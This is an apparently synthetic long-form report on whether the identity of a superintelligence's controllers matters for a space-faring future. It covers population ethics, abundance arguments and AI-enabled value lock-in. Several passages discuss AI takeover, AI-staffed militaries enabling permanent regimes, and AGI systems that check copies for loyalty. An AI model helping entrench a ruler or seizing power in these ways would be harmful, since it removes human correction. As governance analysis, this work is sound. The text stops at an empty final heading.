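# Whether It Matters Who Controls a Superintelligence, If Its Civilisation Spreads Into Space

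## What is being asked, and what must be true for the answer to be yes?

Whether it matters who controls a superintelligence is a question in AI governance and the ethics of the long-term future. It assumes that someone builds a machine far more capable than any human, that the machine does what the people in charge of it want, and that those people go on to shape a civilisation that spreads from Earth to other star systems. Philosophers and other writers on AI disagree about whether such a civilisation would turn out better or worse, over the billions of years it might last, depending on who was in charge, such as the American government, the Chinese government, a company, a single ruler or a broad coalition of countries.

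In this report, *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Its *controllers* are the people or institutions whose goals it serves, and it is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the goals they intend. An aligned superintelligence can serve bad goals. If it worked for a torturer, it would help with the torture. The controllers are not always the people with the highest titles. If a system follows a president's orders only when a company's engineers agree, the president is at most one controller among several.

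### Two futures

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of two possible futures in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In one, an American project reaches superintelligence first and the United States becomes a hegemon that nobody else on Earth can resist. American institutions then decide who may send ships to other stars, who owns what the ships find there, what kinds of new minds people may create, and what rights those minds have. In the other, a Chinese project gets there first, and institutions under the Chinese Communist Party make the same decisions. MacAskill does not assume that either government would stay as it is. Even if the regime changed a great deal in both futures, learning which country had won might still be a reason to revise an estimate of how well things go in the very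 long run.

Alignment succeeds in both futures. Nobody can count on that, but assuming it isolates the effect of the controllers' values. If alignment fails, the AI's own goals steer the future, and the nationality of the people who lost control of it explains little of what follows. One project might be more competent or cautious than another, and so less likely to lose control. That is a reason to care who leads, but it would hold even if all the contenders wanted the same things.

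MacAskill argues that comparing human controllers is not hopeless. Many people believe that a civilisation run by AIs that had seized power would be worse than one run by humans. Since the AIs would probably build a growing civilisation, people who believe this are already ranking two populated futures. He argues that they have no strong reason to refuse to rank an American-led future against a Chinese-led one. He acknowledges that human-led futures may resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI-led one. If so, the difference between American and Chinese leadership could be small, but it would not necessarily be unknowable.

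### How much there is to reach

Space settlement changes the question because so much could be settled. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how many galaxies a civilisation starting from the Sun could ever reach. The number is limited because the expansion of space is accelerating, so sufficiently distant galaxies recede too quickly for anything to catch them. It also depends on the speed at which the civilisation's probes leave.

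| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Furthest distance | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion |

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If the other galaxies had as many, even the slowest of these probes could reach about 3 × 10^19 stars. Many galaxies are smaller, so this estimate is accurate only to within about an order of magnitude.

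In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated the upper limit on what we could reach. A signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius, containing about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. His count exceeds Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because the sphere is larger and partly because they counted only bright galaxies. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships that average a tenth of light speed would reach a thousandth as much matter, which is still some 20 million galaxies.

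The energy needed to set out looks small beside this. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined self-copying payloads of 30 grams, each of which would land, gather material and build whatever came next. Sending two to every galaxy in the 80% row, with fusion rockets for braking, would take six hours of the Sun's output, captured by a swarm of collectors around it. With 500-ton payloads, the same launches would take about 11,400 years of that output. None of this machinery exists, and the calculation is a much better guide to what known physics permits than to what anyone will manage to build.

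If a civilisation expands at all, nearly everything it ever controls would be outside the solar system. The Sun is one of at least 10^19 stars, and it is short-lived compared with the smallest stars, which burn for trillions of years. Earth will stay habitable for only hundreds of millions. Ord expects most of the lives a spacefaring civilisation could support to come after the galaxy groups have lost contact with one another, around 150 billion years from now.

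His figures rest on the standard model of dark energy, the unknown component driving the universe's accelerating expansion, and a different model could change the limits. They are also upper bounds that assume the universe has no other life. Aliens may want some of the same galaxies, and a civilisation may have no way to use the dark matter and thin intergalactic gas that make up about 98% of the matter within reach.

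Ord calculates that waiting a year before setting out loses about one part in five billion of what is reachable, and waiting a million years loses about 0.02%. He concludes that a year's delay makes up for the loss if it improves what the civilisation does in each galaxy by one part in five billion. If the choice of controllers has any perceptible effect on the quality of what the civilisation does there, that choice matters more than a very long head start.

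### Three senses of "matter"

Someone who says it matters who wins may be thinking of people alive now. A Uighur in Xinjiang or a voter in Taipei has obvious reasons to care which government becomes unchallengeable, and those reasons would hold even if no trace of that government remained after ten thousand years.

We can also ask whether the average being would have a better life in the American-led civilisation or the Chinese-led one. Most beings in either might be digital minds, in which case the laws about such minds would matter more than anything now on a party platform. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a society that treats digital minds as people treat software today, as property to use however the owner likes. Its human citizens could be free and rich while the average inhabitant was far worse off than necessary.

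The remaining sense is the total value of the future, which depends on its size as well as its quality. Suppose one hegemon keeps the other galaxies as a nature reserve forever, and its rival fills them with flourishing settlements. We can't tell from either country's present politics which would do which. People alive now might do equally well under both, and so might the average future being. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a single galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a future confined to the solar system. On some environmentalist views, though, the reserve would be better.

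It is also coherent to hold that one hegemon would produce the better average and the other the better total. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a vast number of modest lives can be better than a small number of superb ones. A critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it, may reverse that ranking.

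Most of the long-run argument is about total value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill propose measuring differences in it by setting extinction at zero and comparing gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between it and near-term extinction is better than having the other for certain. More generally, if the better future is worth *B* and the worse one *W*, a certainty of *W* is exactly as good as a gamble that yields *B* with probability *W*/*B* and extinction otherwise. On this measure, someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be worth 90% of an American-led one should accept up to a 10% risk of extinction to swap the first for the second. Many people will recoil from that, and may conclude that the two futures are closer in value than they had thought or that gambles are the wrong measure. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views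 do not allow such comparisons.

### The conditions for a yes

For the controllers' values to make a large difference to the total value of the future, five things have to hold.

1. The controllers' influence lasts for a good part of the civilisation's life.
2. Rival controllers would still want different things after reflection, that is, after examining and revising their values in the light of argument and evidence.
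3. Bargaining between rivals does not remove the difference.
4. The difference is large on the moral view that does the judging.
5. The real contenders differ in the ways that count.

People who doubt that influence lasts say that the effects of present actions "wash out" because later events eventually swamp them. If so, the choice between Washington and Beijing would matter for some centuries and then stop mattering. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill sets three tests for an effect that does not wash out: it could easily have failed to occur, it lasts a meaningful fraction as long as civilisation does, and it predictably changes the expected value of the future. A ruler's taste in architecture might persist for a billion years and still fail the third test, because it gives no one grounds to expect a better or worse future. MacAskill, who gives the clearest "yes", thinks it reasonably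 likely that events within present lifetimes will pass all three tests, largely because advanced AI could make lock-in possible.

If influence does last for ever, but both hegemons ask superintelligent advisers what is worth wanting, heed the answer and end up with the same goals, then it makes no difference in the long run which of them wins. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, thought that even a global dictator might well work out what makes the future valuable and then pursue it. The essay itself argues against expecting such agreement. A "no" reached this way need not be good news, since the winner's identity would also make no difference if both hegemons converged on the same mistake.

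Rivals who never agree about values might still make a deal. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between parties with different moral views, after which both feel that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. For example, if one side wants wilderness and the other wants cities, there are enough galaxies for both. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents competing for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. If every possible winner would honour the same compromise, it would not matter who wins. But a hegemon would no longer need to bargain with anyone, so the rivals may have to make the deal before one of them wins.

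The best-known argument that the difference would be small comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that a technological singularity would create so much abundance that anyone short of a sadist would be an acceptable controller, including Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg. Whether abundance makes the choice of controller unimportant depends on what one values. Someone who wants a long and happy life among friends needs only a tiny fraction of thirty billion billion stars. But if every further galaxy of flourishing lives adds as much value as the last, controllers who waste half the galaxies lose half the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are demanding in roughly this way, and that a future can look wonderful and still fall far short of what was possible.

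Even if values matter enormously in principle, who wins could matter little if the governments and companies with a real chance of winning want much the same things, or fall short to much the same degree. *Convergence and Compromise* reports MacAskill's estimate that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of 5–10% of what it might be. Suppose one contender would achieve 5% and the other 7%. The gap looks trivial beside the 93% that both would miss, and a reformer might sensibly work on raising the figure for whoever wins. But on the gamble measure, it would be worth accepting up to about a 29% risk of extinction to get the better future instead of the worse one, since five is about 71% of seven. Whether the contenders are "about the same" therefore depends heavily on what one compares them with.

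The failure of any one condition can be enough for a "no", so anyone who answers "yes" has to defend all five. But the conditions hold by degrees, and nobody is certain of any of them. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would find about a one-in-six chance that all five hold, and should conclude that the choice of controllers probably does not matter in the long run. Even so, a one-in-six chance of affecting billions of galaxies is a great deal to have at stake.

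The conditions are probably not independent. A ruler who fixes their values early makes their influence last, but also cuts short the reflection that might have brought those values closer to their rivals'. Forethought's essay adds that a dictator would face little pressure to hear opposing arguments, and that dictatorship gives up the gains from trade between people with different moral views. One seizure of power could therefore meet three of the conditions at once, which would make a "yes" more likely than one in six.

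## Would abundance make it unimportant who rules?

The argument that abundance would make it unimportant who rules depends on a view of why rulers mistreat people now. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander thinks Xi Jinping would have no reason to keep putting people in camps after a technological singularity, in which AI packs thousands of years of progress into a few years. In his view, Xi detained the Uighurs because he feared they would revolt against Chinese rule, and nobody could revolt against a ruler who commands a superintelligence.

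Alexander answers common complaints about American leaders in much the same way. Joe Biden could hardly overregulate small businesses if people got whatever they wanted by asking an AI to build it. Mark Zuckerberg could not perpetuate racial inequality among people who changed their bodies whenever they liked. Many political quarrels are about how to divide something scarce, and Alexander expects them to fade when there are star systems to spare. A ruler could stop people from hitting each other and otherwise leave them to enjoy themselves.

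Alexander requires the ruler to have enough decency not to ruin the future and enough sense to take a superintelligence's advice. He admits that his argument relies heavily on excluding sadists, but thinks all three men would pass. People would still have to settle some political questions, such as who gets the stars nearest Earth, when anyone may have children, and whether a person may rewire their own brain for a pleasure they will never want to stop. Alexander would let the National People's Congress, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter settle these questions, and doubts that the choice between them is worth any added risk to human survival.

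### The price of a moon

Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote it for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that AI will soon make human labour worthless and fix everyone's rank permanently. He thinks it unlikely that a few oligarchs will capture everything, and argues that these readers would be fine even then. He points out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, and says their worst case is therefore a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

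When readers objected to the moon, Alexander gave his arithmetic in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, people without capital could stay as well off as they are today on 1% of the world's wealth. If it grew a millionfold, as it might with settlement of the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. These shares would only preserve today's living standards, which for much of the world means staying poor, but doubling or tripling the shares would still cost the rich very little. By comparison, charity in the United States now redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%.

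The clarification also narrows his claim. He accepts that people who lose their jobs first may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. He says that coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy are serious concerns that people should fight. But he sees them as a threat to democracy, freedom and the meaning of life more than as a cause of poverty. So by 2026 he was arguing that abundance would keep people comfortable under almost any owner, which someone can believe while still caring a great deal who the owner is.

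### Satiable and linear values

Comfort for everyone would be enough for someone whose values are *satiable*, meaning that a small share of resources almost fully meets them. The wish for a long and happy life among friends is probably satiable. But the wish for as much happiness as possible is *linear*, meaning that each extra unit of resources adds as much value as the last.

An example with invented round numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose a civilisation can reach 10^20 stars, and its ruler keeps 99.9% of them and divides the remaining 10^17 equally among the 10 billion people alive. Each person gets 10 million stars.

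Suppose, too, that a person with *s* stars gets a fraction *s*/(*s* + 1) of everything they could want for themselves, so one star gives them half. Ten million stars give them 99.99999%. Getting all the other stars from the ruler as well would add less than one part in ten million. If everyone's values were like this, it would make no sense to risk anything for a more generous ruler.

On a linear view, the gift secures at most 0.1% of the value that was possible, and the future depends almost entirely on what the ruler does with the remainder. His stinginess hardly matters if he fills it with flourishing settlements, but if he wastes it on monuments, the future is at best a thousandth as good as it could have been. A second ruler who wasted 99% instead of 99.9% would produce a future up to ten times as good, though the people receiving the stars would hardly notice the difference.

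One person can easily hold both kinds of value. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) want life from Earth to reach its full potential eventually, and they also want progress to come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. They say the weight given to each depends on the actor's own values. Giving people now alive longer, healthier lives would use very little of the reachable universe, so an actor who cared only about that could let almost anyone have the other galaxies.

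One of the political questions that Alexander thinks would remain is whether anyone should be allowed to send trillions of children across the galaxy at nearly the speed of light. He says in passing that nobody should, and he is content to leave the decision to a corporate charter. But to someone with linear values, such as a supporter of the total view, whether to fill the galaxy with happy people may be the most important decision anyone ever makes.

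### Pleasant futures that fall short

*No Easy Eutopia* gives the fullest reply to the argument from abundance. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" that resembles the future Alexander has in mind. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Many people would say that a future could hardly be better than this.

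In the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. They conclude that on most plausible moral views, common-sense utopia falls far short of this standard. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures.

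One reason is size. On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to a civilisation's size, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way but left the other reachable galaxies unused would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, with only a hundred billion people, would achieve far less.

A large civilisation could still lose most of its potential value through a single mistake. For example, it could be wrong about what wellbeing is. It might fill a galaxy with blissful minds that have no friendship or knowledge, when those things matter in themselves, or with scholars and lovers, when only pleasant experience matters and the same resources could have supported far more of it. A society that gave digital minds too few rights might wrong most of its inhabitants, but full voting rights would soon hand control to whichever minds copied themselves fastest,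 and some people would regard that as the loss of everything distinctively human. A broadly liberal society might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. In any of these cases the inhabitants could be content, and they might even have engineered themselves to be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw can do so much damage. They score a future from 0 to 1 on each of five independent factors, with every score equally likely, and multiply the scores. The average future is worth about 0.03. The best feasible future, which they define here as one better than 99.9% of the others, is worth 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, or about 7% of the best feasible one.

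Much of this result comes from treating the factors as independent. A civilisation wise enough to get one right would probably do better on the others too. If each future had the same score on all five factors, about one in eight would be at least half as good as the best, compared with about one in 65 if the scores were independent. Most futures fall well short either way, but good ones are considerably more common if the scores are correlated.

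Multiplying the factors also affects how much the choice of ruler matters. Suppose two hegemons score equally badly on four factors, but one scores 0.8 on its treatment of digital minds and the other 0.4. The first one's future is twice as good, even if both fall far short of the ideal. Abundance might raise the score for material comfort to nearly 1 under both, but the first future would still be twice as good.

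Their other argument is that some uses of a given quantity of matter might be far more valuable than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and in one survey over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. If the best arrangements of matter are far better than ordinary good ones, a ruler could fill every galaxy with free and happy people and still miss most of the possible value. The survey is weak evidence for this, since we can infer little from it about minds that engineers might design from scratch. But even if we think only that the best uses might be enormously better than the rest, they still dominate the expected value.

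Moorhouse and MacAskill are estimating how futures turn out when nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. A ruler who made that effort might succeed. But they deny that merely tolerable rulers will bring it about just because everyone is rich.

On a linear view, a kind ruler with ordinary tastes can therefore be a worry too. Nearly anyone offered a common-sense utopia would accept it, and proposing something stranger would win few votes. The result would be a pretty good future that ruled out a vastly better one. People that rich might want more, since they already tend to imagine the future in space and would learn with superintelligent help how much more they could do. But expanding into space only meets the requirement of size, and a civilisation could spread to every reachable galaxy while keeping the mistakes it started with.

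Someone with linear values may also be indifferent to who rules if every contender would settle for a pretty good future. Alexander's reader is indifferent because every outcome is good enough, whereas this person considers every outcome nearly worthless compared with what might have been.

### Could a reasonable view be easier to please?

The obvious objection is that linear values are too extreme to guide anybody. They rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above the certainty of a common-sense utopia around our own Sun. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical and that their own conclusion is not intuitive, since it implies we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction rather than the guarantee of many truly wonderful futures. Someone who is surer that the guarantee is better than they are that the argument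 is sound can reasonably reject one of the argument's premises.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most views that put a ceiling on value are also hard to satisfy. The premise that value grows without limit is still the natural one to reject, because with a ceiling, a common-sense utopia might already achieve most of the possible value. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a great many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over so small a range the curve is nearly straight, so in practice the view is linear again.

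One could apply the ceiling to humanity's own contribution, but then it matters whether the view caps goods and bads separately or together. Suppose it caps them separately and symmetrically, and one happy star system gets halfway to the ceiling on goods. One star system's worth of suffering then gets halfway to the limit on bads. A civilisation of 10^22 stars that devoted one star's resources to terrible things would lose about half of all achievable value, even if everything else went perfectly. On this view, it would matter enormously whether a ruler tolerated even a little cruelty.

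The remaining version subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a mostly great future is probably easy to reach on this view, but they object that the view has strange implications. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by enough galaxies of happiness, the future as a whole would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction, because if there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of horror can outweigh a large chance of paradise.

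These implications count against the view, but linear values also have implications that most people would refuse to act on. The whole inquiry, like the gamble measure it relies on, also assumes that we can compare any two futures, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a very substantive assumption. Someone who cares about the people who will actually exist, and has no opinion on whether a billion more galaxies of people would be better, is not obviously mistaken.

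They also question whether even a linear view would value every galaxy equally. A utilitarian might put a civilisation's resources towards some tiny chance of creating infinite value. The civilisation would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less than the one before, and the last 99.9% of the stars might add little. They reply that the civilisation would still have to aim at something very specific, which a ruler with ordinary tastes is unlikely to choose.

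Most people will be unsure which kind of view is right. Suppose someone divides their confidence equally between three views, one of which values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 of the best feasible future and the other two at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly great after all. But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. On that assumption, the discovery in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than astronomers had thought should have cut the weight of linear values to less than a billionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd and think that linear views should probably count for more, though they don't press the point. In a note, they mention the counterargument that the influence of linear views should be concentrated in possible worlds with far more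 to gain than ours, which would leave these views little influence in this one.

### Would a secure ruler relax?

People with satiable values still need the ruler to leave them alone and give them something. Alexander's reason for expecting the ruler to leave them alone is hard to test, because no ruler in history has had the security he imagines. Every dictator so far has had to think about generals, heirs, foreign armies and old age.

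The nearest case may be our own power over farm animals, which cannot rebel, vote or emigrate. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that tens of billions of them live in misery every year. Our complete safety from chickens has not led us to treat them well, because confining them makes eggs and meat cheaper. An optimist can answer that a rich enough civilisation would get its meat without raising animals. That may be true, but this answer relies only on abundance, not on the rulers' safety.

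People also mistreat one another because of what they believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments to prevailing moral beliefs rather than to a shortage of resources. That seems too strong for slavery, which made many owners rich, but it is more plausible for rules about religion and sex. A ruler who regards apostasy as a grave wrong has the same reason to forbid it after the singularity as before. Similarly, a government that detains people partly to change what they think may want to keep detaining them after they have stopped being dangerous.

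Superintelligence would also make repression much cheaper. Governments now have to pay guards and informers, and they lose the work that prisoners would have done, so they often decide that persecuting people is not worth the trouble. If the cost falls along with the danger, a ruler's mild dislike might be enough to decide how a whole population lives. The ruler's character could then matter more than it does today.

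Abundance also cannot satisfy a wish to be above other people. Alexander mentions the person who minds that a neighbour's moon is 20% bigger. This is harmless in a neighbour, but a ruler who wants everyone else to be lower than himself can always arrange it, and having more stars would give him no reason to stop.

A ruler's willingness to take advice gives less protection than it seems to, because an aligned superintelligence will give excellent advice on how to reach whatever goals the ruler already has. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that people will train AI advisers towards convenient conclusions, for example that digital minds are just tools. A ruler who followed that advice could treat digital minds, who may be most of the population, as property.

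### Gifts to people with nothing to bargain with

Alexander's figures suggest that generosity could fall a long way and still be enough. But the 25% that American government redistributes is a poor guide to what a ruler with a superintelligence would give. He explained why in an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. National power now depends on a strong economy, which needs educated and fairly free workers. Those workers can demand first democracy and then a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour removes much of the reason to keep them happy. Alexander expects existing democracies to last at least a while, and thinks it fairly likely that governments will tax great fortunes. But that depends on governments staying in charge and having to answer to voters.

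Without bargaining power, people would have to rely on charity. Charitable giving, at 2% of income, exceeds even the higher of Alexander's two targets, and it is dependable because it comes from a great many donors. Suppose 3,000 magnates own equal shares of everything, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving away 1%. About 300 of them will give, so everyone else will receive about 0.1% of all wealth, which was plenty in the example with the stars. If a single ruler owns everything and has the same one-in-ten chance of giving, the expected gift is just as large, but there is a 90% chance that everyone else gets nothing. So anyone who wants only a modest share has a strong reason to prefer many owners to one. Amodei's pledge offers little reassurance, because once he owned galaxies, perhaps nobody could make him keep it.

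A more hopeful argument is that abundance itself makes people generous, because a rich person's selfish desires are eventually satisfied and the remaining wealth would go to their altruistic aims. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, reports Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply that the surplus goes to whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied. A desire to build monuments or spread a religion may be as inexhaustible as benevolence, and altruistic aims can also be mistaken.

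Alexander's earlier essay also suggests that people without capital might have some leverage. There are about 3,000 billionaires and hundreds of billions of stars in the galaxy. If each billionaire became the god-king of a different planet, he would need subjects, and people could choose the planet that offered the best terms. This might work if there were many god-kings who wanted human company, but under a single hegemon people would have no rival ruler to move to. Alexander also considers plutocrats who fill their colonies with their own descendants or with people they have designed, and he expects them to treat these colonists well. The plutocrats would not need the people left on Earth, who would soon be a tiny fraction of humanity.

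Even a generous gift of stars can run out if the population keeps growing. If everyone started with ten million stars, about 23 doublings of the population would reduce that to one star each. At one doubling every 25 years, that would take less than six centuries, and digital minds might copy themselves in minutes. Alexander sees the same problem with a universal basic income, and says some authority would have to limit how many children people have. Whoever controlled the superintelligence could set that limit and decide whether a digital copy counted as a child, as property or as a person with a claim to a star.

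## Could a controller's values last for millions of years?

A ruler's decision about who counts as a child or a person would shape the long-run future only if it outlasted the ruler. Few political arrangements have lasted more than a few centuries. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could change this. They think it would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

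Finnveden and colleagues think that a civilisation could settle into many different stable forms, and that early events could decide which. Other views of the long-run future leave little for the first controllers to decide. Humanity might be nearly certain to die out within a million years, competition might turn all surviving life into whatever reproduces fastest, moral reflection might lead everyone to the same goal, or people might always be too unpredictable for anyone to foresee their choices over the next thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but accept that someone could reasonably argue for any of the other outcomes.

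### What counts as lock-in

A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time, by their definition, if it was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Human extinction would count as a lock-in event.

*Global value lock-in* happens when powerful actors, who might have ended up adopting many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for lock-in that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

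The probability that a controller's values will last is judged from the standpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict the weather. This observer knows more than the people living in any one civilisation, so their future could be locked in before any of them noticed.

Ord's *The Precipice* defines lock-in differently, as when key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying for whom change is impossible. For example, an AI guard built to dislike a reform might be able to permit it but never do so.

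MacAskill's Forethought essay makes a similar complaint about the term "lock-in". It suggests a trap with no exit, but in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course and won't. A locked-in society might also keep changing, for instance by repeating the same booms and busts for ever. He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but it draws no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence. He therefore prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, which covers any effect that passes his three tests.

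Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also makes no distinction between a tyrant who permanently fixes his first guess and a society that has thought for millennia and is unlikely to change its mind.

### Why regimes have fallen so far

Many regimes have fallen to foreigners. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A hegemon that governed the whole world would have no foreigners to conquer it or to make its members doubt its ideology.

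Death removes even rulers whom nobody can defeat, and Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AGI might produce medicines that stop ageing, and AI officials would not age. However, Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years, presumably because dictators usually lose power for other reasons.

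New technology can also change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. These changes would end at *technological maturity*, when people have invented nearly every important technology that is possible. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant coalition could be safe from them sooner. Once it can produce as many loyal AI workers as it likes, a new invention is unlikely to favour a powerless faction's values so strongly that the faction wins.

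Rulers also depend on soldiers, police and officials, and a coup can succeed when enough of them join in or stand aside. If AI systems aligned with the regime did all those jobs, they would do neither, and a popular uprising would have to defeat the army without help from deserters.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), adds that governments have never been able to watch or control most of what goes on in their own countries. If people were digital and lived as software, whoever ran the servers could see everything. He also notes that today's elected governments keep changing things to try to improve them. They might stop if there was little left to improve.

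That leaves natural disasters. Ord puts the risk of a natural disaster permanently ruining humanity's prospects at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have about a 63% chance of meeting such a disaster within a million years. An AI-run civilisation should be tougher. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines running on nuclear power could keep running until the dust cleared.

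The long record of fallen regimes is therefore weaker evidence against a lasting regime than it first appears. But Sandberg's four-year figure suggests that removing one cause of collapse would do little to make a regime last. The argument by Finnveden and colleagues requires AGI to remove nearly all the causes together.

### Storing a ruler's judgement

Suppose a hegemon wants to enforce a constitution for ever. Its founders could write the text down, but later generations would have to guess how it applied to things the founders never imagined. The Bible, for example, still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers how it applies to gene editing.

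Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind as well. This could be a whole-brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain that thinks as the original did. It could also be a new kind of AI that has questioned the founders at length about difficult cases and has enough information about them to predict what they would have said. Either could judge situations that nobody foresaw, so a ruler could preserve a goal as vague as "keep decisions democratic" without spelling out every application.

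MacAskill describes how the hegemon might use such a mind. The hegemon would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to that AGI in disputes. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places. Because the working copies would learn and change over the years, the hegemon would periodically restart the original and have it check whether they were still loyal. To do something similar today, Americans would have to bring back Madison and Hamilton to hear cases.

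A government could lock in a constitution at home without ruling the world, and two rivals could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country could commit itself irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, though retaliation would hurt it too.

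### The arithmetic of copying

Stored data decays because hardware wears out and cosmic rays flip bits, the ones and zeros that make up digital information. The remedy is to keep several copies of every bit, compare them regularly, and reset any copy that differs from the majority.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, and the institution repairs all of them once a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With 15 copies, at least eight have to fail in the same year.

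| Copies of one bit | Chance of a wrong majority in a year | Chance over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 15 | 6 in 10^13 | 0.06% |
| 37 | 1.5 in 10^28 | 1.5 in 10^19 |

A mind would take up far more than one bit. A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, and with 15 copies of each, nearly 5,000 bits would go wrong every year. With 37 copies of each, the petabyte would have about a 99.9% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. Each additional pair of copies cuts the failure rate about 25-fold, which is why so few are enough.

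Real hardware is much more reliable than this. Finnveden and colleagues posted a summary of their work on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022, and Finnveden worked out a more realistic case in a reply to a reader. He assumed an error rate of about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day for ordinary computer memory. With daily repairs, five copies of each bit would keep a petabyte intact for a billion years with 99.99% probability. An earthquake or a careless technician can destroy all the copies in one building, so he also assumed five sites, each with its own five copies. If each site had a 0.1% chance of disaster on any day, and the institution replaced destroyed sites within a day, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one site was always intact over that period. This takes 25 times the original storage.

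The reader wondered whether using 24/25 of its storage for backups would weaken a civilisation against its competitors. Finnveden thought it might if the civilisation backed up all its data this way, but that it would need to do so only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a fault in software that every copy runs could corrupt all of them at once. Majority voting also protects only the data, so if the original system had poor judgement, fifteen perfect copies of it would make the same bad decisions.

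### Loyal staff and weak rivals

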